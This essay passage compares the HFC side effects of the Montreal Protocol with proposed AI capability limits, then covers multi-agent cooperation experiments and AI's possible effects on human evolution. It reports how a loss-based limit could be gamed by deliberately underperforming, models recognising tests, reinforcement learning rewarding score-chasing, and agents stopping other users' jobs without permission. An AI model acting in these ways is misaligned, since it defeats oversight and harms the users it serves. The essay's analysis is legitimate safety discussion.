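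Manufacturers now needed chemicals that cooled well, had low flammability and toxicity, and contained no chlorine. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) met these requirements, and one of them, HFC-134a, replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and car air conditioners. But the carbon-fluorine bonds that help make HFCs stable also absorb heat leaving the Earth. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty selected against chlorine, and a strong warming effect spread as a correlated trait of the replacements.

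Experts foresaw that HFCs, which were proposed as substitutes for CFCs, would warm the planet. The atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs trap heat. In 1990 Donald Fisher of DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, and colleagues estimated in *Nature* how much the proposed substitutes would warm the planet. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave similar figures that year, before HFCs were in wide use.

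Governments had good reason to go ahead anyway. The main CFC in refrigerators warms the planet about seven times as much per tonne as HFC-134a, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. It was clear in 1990 that HFCs would cause some warming, but it was harder to foresee how much HFC people would use. The likely size of the effect became clear only about two decades later. In 2009 the Dutch scientist Guus Velders and colleagues projected that demand for cooling, mostly in developing countries, would raise yearly HFC emissions by 2050 to the equivalent of 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

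Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the treaty should cover HFCs. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. It requires countries to cut their use of HFCs by 80 to 85% by the late 2040s. A United Nations scientific assessment in 2022 estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

This correction was possible partly because the treaty required expert reviews at least every four years, and its members already met regularly. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and some had newer substitutes to sell. The damage also fades, because HFC-134a lasts about 14 years in the air on average, so only about 14% of it remains 28 years after emissions stop.

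Scientists also measured the air instead of relying on countries' reports. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

One of the newer substitutes, now used in many cars, breaks down within weeks into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. Scientists disagree about how much harm the acid may do. Cooperation has made the decline of CFCs, and now of HFCs, fairly predictable, but each agreement has left the effects of the next substitute uncertain. This was a favourable case because the chemicals were few, anyone with the right instruments could detect them, and their use changed slowly enough for the treaty to keep up, even though it took 26 years to act on estimates made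 in 1990.

### A limit on perplexity

Leaders of AI companies now describe a commitment problem of their own. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. It accepted a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only a law could ensure everyone complied.

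Six of the companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court.

In November, Jakub Pachocki made a more definite proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies would agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and not exceed it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Then they would set the next limit. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

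Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. He reports its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss because researchers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. On OpenAI's own computer code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

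Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. An agreement to stop at 0.70 would therefore solve the commitment problem if everyone kept it, but most of the knowledge problem would remain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and that Microsoft's AI chief objects that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

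Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but he thinks that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a general index of capability:

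| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. The three permitted models score 139.5 on average, which is higher than GPT-4.5's score.

Kaplan also warns that the measure is easy to game, as Goodhart's law would suggest. A company near the limit would want its model to score worse at prediction than it could. It might, for example, leave most computer code out of pretraining, so that the model predicted the test's code badly, and teach it to program afterwards.

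But an agreement can change which models spread even if nobody cheats. Without a limit on pretraining, a company can improve its models through better pretraining or more reinforcement learning. Once pretraining reaches the limit, only reinforcement learning can give a company an advantage, so the models that had the most of it will win customers. Kaplan worries that flawed training tasks can teach a model to chase scores or behave in other misaligned ways. The limit would then favour such habits, just as the ban on CFCs favoured greenhouse gases, although no one would have agreed to either result.

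IT之家 reports some evidence that this trade could be a bad one, because companies that kept pretraining small might end up with worse-behaved models. On Anthropic's automated tests, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, and two models of intermediate size scored in between. Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, which could explain some of the difference.

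His criticism is strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, which OpenAI didn't propose. Pachocki also wants "other measurements" and lists as a weakness that his own measure neglects later training. The measure's usefulness also seems to change over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal. The figures fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A regulator who relied on perplexity would have missed most of the progress before 2026, but might have caught much of it since.

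### Cooperation among AI agents

The parties that cooperate are increasingly AI agents, which experimenters can observe more closely than companies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a shared goal, so no agent could gain by defecting.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. This was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 of them, which would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team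 of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

Teams caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent did, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points with Opus 4.7. Each programmer was assigned one part of the program, and nobody was assigned to check whether the whole program missed patients. This is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each assume that somebody else will call for help.

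Across all five models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team did. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. This statistical adjustment doesn't prove that failures at these steps caused the gap, but a remedy aimed at them, making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help.

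The size of the gap was hard to foresee. On a second task, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models there, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company that had tested its team only on news articles would have had little warning of how the same model would behave with patients. All five models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models might behave differently.

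Agents that serve different people also have a commitment problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. They compared one coordinator serving everyone with teams where each user had a separate agent.

In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted more work done overnight than their budget allowed. In one case, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed almost three times the available budget. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result on average. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. More agents also sat idle in larger groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents did something in groups of four, but only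 10% in groups of sixteen.

More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, agents could also read shared notes. Opus 5 teams there both booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient they displaced in 81% of cases without direct messages, and in about 70% with them. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the request went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often committed to the order before receiving it.

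The remedies were also specific. A team leader told to put the most valuable work first helped groups of four and eight beat the coordinator on the computing budget. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings with Opus 5, letting only a leader check out hardly helped (agents honoured the request in 47% of reruns, against 46% with no change). Making agents read their messages before checking out raised the figure to 73%. Both studies suggest that good cooperation depends on details that people discover by trying it. Companies may not fail in the same ways, because they have lawyers, memories and reputations that these agents lacked.

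### What an agreement needs when its effects are unknown

If an agreement selects for whatever it doesn't measure, it should use several measures. A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 140 would have caught o1 and o3 as well as GPT-4.5. The measures should also cover different kinds of harm. In the computing scenarios, agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Groups where this happened usually achieved more in total, so judging them only by total output would have favoured agents that interfere.

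Selection will still act on whatever the measures leave out, so somebody has to look for effects that nobody has listed, as scientists did for CFCs by measuring the air. Amodei proposes placing outside assessors inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Kaplan also wants resident auditors, and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring. A recent case shows why access matters. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the evaluation group METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

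Anthropic withheld some details, partly because they might help others go faster. This is an obstacle to pooling information, since the facts that would help everyone foresee the effects of AI may also help rivals compete. Letting assessors see the facts and publish only their conclusions is a reasonable compromise, although outsiders then have to trust the assessors.

An agreement also needs reviews frequent enough to keep up with what it governs. A review every four years was enough for refrigerants, but if AI capability doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold between such reviews. It may be better to tie reviews to events, as Amodei does in proposing a risk assessment before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally. A review also helps little if members can't act on it quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals the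 treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. But adding HFCs took a formal amendment, which each country had to ratify.

Finally, the members need a way to stop using a model they have already adopted. Pachocki describes what would allow companies to go beyond a limit, but not what they would do if a model within that limit turned out to be dangerous. They could agree in advance to keep an older model running and to retain staff who can work without the new one, so that it would be practical to withdraw the new model together. Kaplan suggests that companies wait before using a new model to develop its successors. This would give people a chance to find a flaw before later models inherited it.

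None of this works for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. When countries stop producing the refrigerant HFC-134a, the gas already in the air gradually breaks down, but copies of a model remain, and their new owners may never have joined the agreement.

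## Whether AI will change selection on humans

A technology can affect which of its users leave descendants. Dairying is a well-documented precedent. Early farmers in Europe kept animals for milk because it was good food. Over thousands of years, and without anyone intending it, their descendants became better at digesting milk.

### Milk and the people who drank it

Mammals normally make much less lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, after weaning. Some people carry a gene variant that lets them keep making it for life. Such variants evolved independently in at least five human populations, according to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* (Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues, 2014). A recent review, *Unlocking Ethiopia’s genomic landscape and its global significance*, puts the share of people who still make lactase as adults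 at nearly 35%.

*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed, Davey-Smith and colleagues, 2022) mapped milk use over the past 9,000 years from about 7,000 traces of fat in pottery at more than 550 sites. Europeans used milk widely from the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers. But the lactase persistence variant was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe, according to *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009). For thousands of years, then, people consumed milk that most adults couldn't fully digest.

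Evershed and colleagues found that signs of famine and disease, such as unstable populations and dense settlement, explained the spread of the lactose tolerance variant better than how much milk people used. Milk can cause diarrhoea in adults without the variant, which is unpleasant for a healthy person but can kill someone who is starving or already ill. The University of Bristol's *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe* explains that in such conditions, people without the variant were more likely to die before or during their reproductive years.

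Researchers disagree about when this happened. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, infer strong selection in Europe until about 100 generations (roughly 2,500 years) ago, and much weaker selection since. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* found no sign of selection in the Bronze and Iron Ages and a rapid rise only in the historical period. Both could be partly right, because a rare variant can spread for a long time before it is common enough for some tests to detect. Migration also spread the variant. In South Asia, according to *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, groups with more ancestry from steppe herders carry it more often, and this ancestry accounts for almost all the differences in its frequency between groups.

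A geneticist living among the first herders could have predicted the direction of this change. It happened in several places, which suggests the prediction would have been sound. But she couldn't have predicted when it would happen from how much milk people drank, because the timing seems to have depended on later famines and diseases.

### Genes, customs and deliberate choice

Genetic selection on humans happens when people with some gene variants leave more children than others. Cultural selection happens when some customs spread more than others, either because people copy them or because those who follow them have more children to teach. Some biologists also consider a merger, in which people and AI systems would become parts of a single unit that reproduces as a whole.

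Animal breeders estimate genetic change with a short equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the parents' average for a trait, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for their whole generation. It is the selection term in Price's equation. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average.

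Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.3, and in each generation the parents' average is 0.1 standard deviations above the average of their whole generation. The trait's average then rises by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.12 in a century of four generations. If the trait follows a bell curve, about 55% of people would then be above the old average instead of 50%. The proportional change is larger at the extremes. The share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3% to 3.0%.

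Even this would be fast by historical standards. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people and found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted. Genetic scores that predict traits such as body fat in people today had changed by about one standard deviation in ten thousand years, or 0.01 standard deviations per century, a twelfth of the pace in the example. Outside one group of immune genes, the typical strength of selection on a variant was 0.86% per generation. At that rate, a variant's frequency would rise from 10% to about 10.3% in a century.

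Habits can spread much faster than gene variants because people can adopt them at any age, from anyone. With a 10% advantage, the flattering assistants went from half of their market to 99% in 49 rounds. A round could be a year for a habit, but it is a generation for a gene variant, so the same change would take about 1,200 years. If AI changes how people court, raise children or spend their evenings, most of the effect over the next century will probably come through habits, with little change in genes.

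Parents can also choose genes deliberately. Suppose a couple using IVF has five embryos and picks the one with the highest genetic score for a trait, and the score explains 10% of the variation in that trait. In theory, their child would be about 0.26 standard deviations higher on the trait than if they had picked an embryo at random. That is nearly nine times the example's change of 0.03 per generation, but about one birth in nine would have to involve such a choice to raise the population's average by 0.03. AI could make the scores more accurate, while fashion, law and the price of IVF would determine the direction and speed of change.

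Such choices could have side effects. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant which greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, a harmful reaction to gluten, rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 20% in 4,000 years. It presumably spread because it protected people against some infection. In a news report on the study, Whalen reports the researchers' warning that removing harmful variants may be more complicated than people thought if nobody knows what advantage they once gave. Parents who selected against the coeliac variant might deprive their grandchildren of protection they would need.

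### Memory, attention and company

In "How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?", a paper for *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks suggested several ways AI might alter human evolution. He summarised it in the Live Science article *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. He compares people now to wolves at the start of dog domestication around 30,000 years ago, when humans unintentionally made wolves tamer by chasing away or killing the more aggressive and nervous ones.

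Brooks argues that human brains have shrunk over recent millennia because writing and shared knowledge left individuals with less to remember, and that AI could continue this. But anthropologists dispute whether brains shrank recently, let alone why. Relying on AI for memory would only remove a disadvantage of having a smaller brain. For selection to shrink brains, people with smaller ones would also need to have more surviving children. Safer births could give them that advantage, since smaller heads are easier to deliver, but a baby's large head is now much less dangerous where surgeons can perform caesareans.

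Brooks also compares AI to a species that lives in close association with another. Computers and people have helped each other so far, but a helpful partner can evolve into a parasite. He thinks social media already takes time that many users need for sleep and other people. If AI became even better at holding attention, and this affected who had children, people might evolve more resistance to it.

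Brooks links AI to reproduction most directly through "artificial intimacy", meaning technology that imitates friendship or romance. People might evolve to be warier of conversations through screens, or they might become more solitary and feel less lonely without human company. These predictions are opposites, so this part of his argument isn't a forecast of which way selection will go. Brooks says he may well be wrong. According to Neuroscience News, he also accepts in his paper that cultural effects may outweigh genetic ones in the near term.

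It is still unclear whether AI companions affect how many children people have. They can't explain most of the fall in birth rates, which began long before they existed. South Korea's rate fell below one child per woman in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Even if AI companions led everyone to have half as many children, that wouldn't be selection, because the next generation would be smaller but genetically much the same.

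Suppose instead that the fifth of people who most enjoy artificial company have 1.2 children each on average, and everyone else has 1.6. If the taste for such company follows a bell curve, the selection differential is about −0.07 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, the taste would weaken by about 0.02 standard deviations per generation. So even if this group had a quarter fewer children than everyone else, people would hardly change genetically in a century, and the small change would be toward enjoying artificial company less. The direction would reverse if the same people used AI to find human partners they would otherwise never have met, and so had more children than everyone else.

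### People and AI as one individual

In a 2025 opinion piece, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that selection acts on as a whole. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints their opening, which describes a hypothetical AI system spread through society that advises people, learns from them and increasingly shapes what they do. The system wouldn't copy itself, but competition could favour systems that last and coordinate people well.

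Rainey and Hochberg's precedent is the complex cell, which arose when two kinds of microbe merged. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) suggests that in a human–AI equivalent, people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The institute calls the idea speculative but lists early signs, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs of influence and dependence, but people also depend on electricity without forming an individual with the power grid. Rainey and Hochberg think it is hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

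An experiment in Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, shows how a rule imposed from outside can make two partners into one unit of selection. Researchers put red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. An equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they discarded mixtures at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the yellowest mixtures, both colours survived.

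For people, the equivalent rule might be a law requiring everyone to have a personal AI device and to copy its contents to their children's devices. Selection could then favour some combinations of person and AI over others, without any change to human genes. Rainey expects people and their AIs to become more dependent on each other until the law is no longer needed. That prediction is based on mathematical models, and the bacteria don't demonstrate it.

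He also considers the objection that AI is just another tool, like a hammer. People and hammers have shaped each other too, but a hammer can't learn from its owner and respond within seconds. This difference is a reason to expect people to depend more closely on AI, but a tool that learns still needs some way to pass from parents to children.

### A transition from inside a lineage

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey discusses transitions that begin when a lineage produces a new component from within. Usually such a component stays part of its maker or, like a tool, depends on it. Occasionally it becomes a separate lineage, as some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils have done by spreading from one animal to another and evolving for many generations. In an autogenic transition, the component would instead become part of what parents pass on to their offspring.

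Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit a case in which AI lasts and improves without reproducing. Such systems may change which people have children, but a person and a chatbot don't produce new pairs that resemble them. The pair would come closer to a transition if institutions let people reproduce only together with a particular AI system.

If AI systems copied themselves and evolved separately, people could form partnerships with them like those between species. The two would have to stay together reliably, each would have to benefit from the other's success, and something would have to limit their conflicts. The inherited device doesn't require a separate AI lineage, only a stable rule that links each child's AI to the parents' AI. Rainey considers this device the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

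His most plausible example may be a business. Firms compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. The market might then favour the firms whose copies resembled them most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's decisions. This could happen much faster than a change in families, because it wouldn't depend on children growing up.

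Building part of such a unit wouldn't necessarily put people in charge of it. The complex cell arose from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondria's position. But his paper sets out how biologists could recognise such a transition and doesn't predict that one will happen, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) points out.

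### Shared use and steady pressure

Differences in family size can change the traits of people's AI assistants only if children's assistants resemble their parents'. The breeder's equation can estimate the change if we replace heritability with the strength of that resemblance. Suppose people with cautious assistants have more children, so that the parents' assistants are 0.5 standard deviations more cautious than average. If children's assistants keep 80% of that difference, average caution rises by 0.4 standard deviations. If every child gets the newest model, this kind of selection has no effect. At present, people usually replace their AI models within a few years, and millions use the same ones, which also leaves little variation between families.

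Depending on an AI doesn't make a person and the AI a single mind either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) notes that a driver may be unable to manage without a navigation system, yet the system remains an outside aid. Shi thinks a person and an AI would form a single mind only if they maintained and revised shared memories over time, and finds no evidence that any pair does so yet.

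AI may also change too quickly to exert a steady pressure on human genes. Lactase stayed useful because milk changed little over thousands of years, whereas chatbots soon become obsolete. When pressures change, selection can reverse. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant that makes people vulnerable to tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases had become common. A forecast made 3,000 years ago by extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further rise.

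This objection is strong against forecasts based on a particular product, but weaker if successive products have something in common, as successive ways of farming did. Colbran and colleagues estimate that selection of about 1% on a gene for processing fats, probably an adaptation to eating more plants, stayed fairly constant in Europe while farming changed. Future AI companions might likewise all be cheap, patient and available at any hour. Even so, a pressure that lasted a century would act on only about four generations.

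### What could be checked within decades

Researchers could find out within a few years whether AI companions affect relationships by offering them to some single people and not others and following both groups. Measuring the effect on births will take longer. Most people who are 20 now will have finished having children by about 2050, and researchers who had recorded their traits and use of AI could then measure the selection differential directly. Researchers could also detect a shift of 0.03 standard deviations in a genetic score by comparing 20,000 people in one generation with 20,000 in the next, which gives a standard error of about 0.01, but migration could produce a shift of the same size.

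Rainey's conditions can also be tested. As today's children get their own assistants, researchers can measure whether these resemble their parents' assistants more than they resemble strangers' assistants. If they don't, families and their AI systems aren't forming lineages, however much they rely on each other. Researchers could use business records to find out sooner whether firms that copy an AI system to new sites produce similar firms, and whether those firms outcompete others. Shi proposes tests of shared memory, such as whether an AI's record of an event changes how its user later remembers the event, and whether the user's memory changes the record.

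Brooks's forecast about brain size is much harder to check. At the pace of 0.12 standard deviations in a century, average brain volume would change by only about 1%, which a change in childhood nutrition could easily hide.
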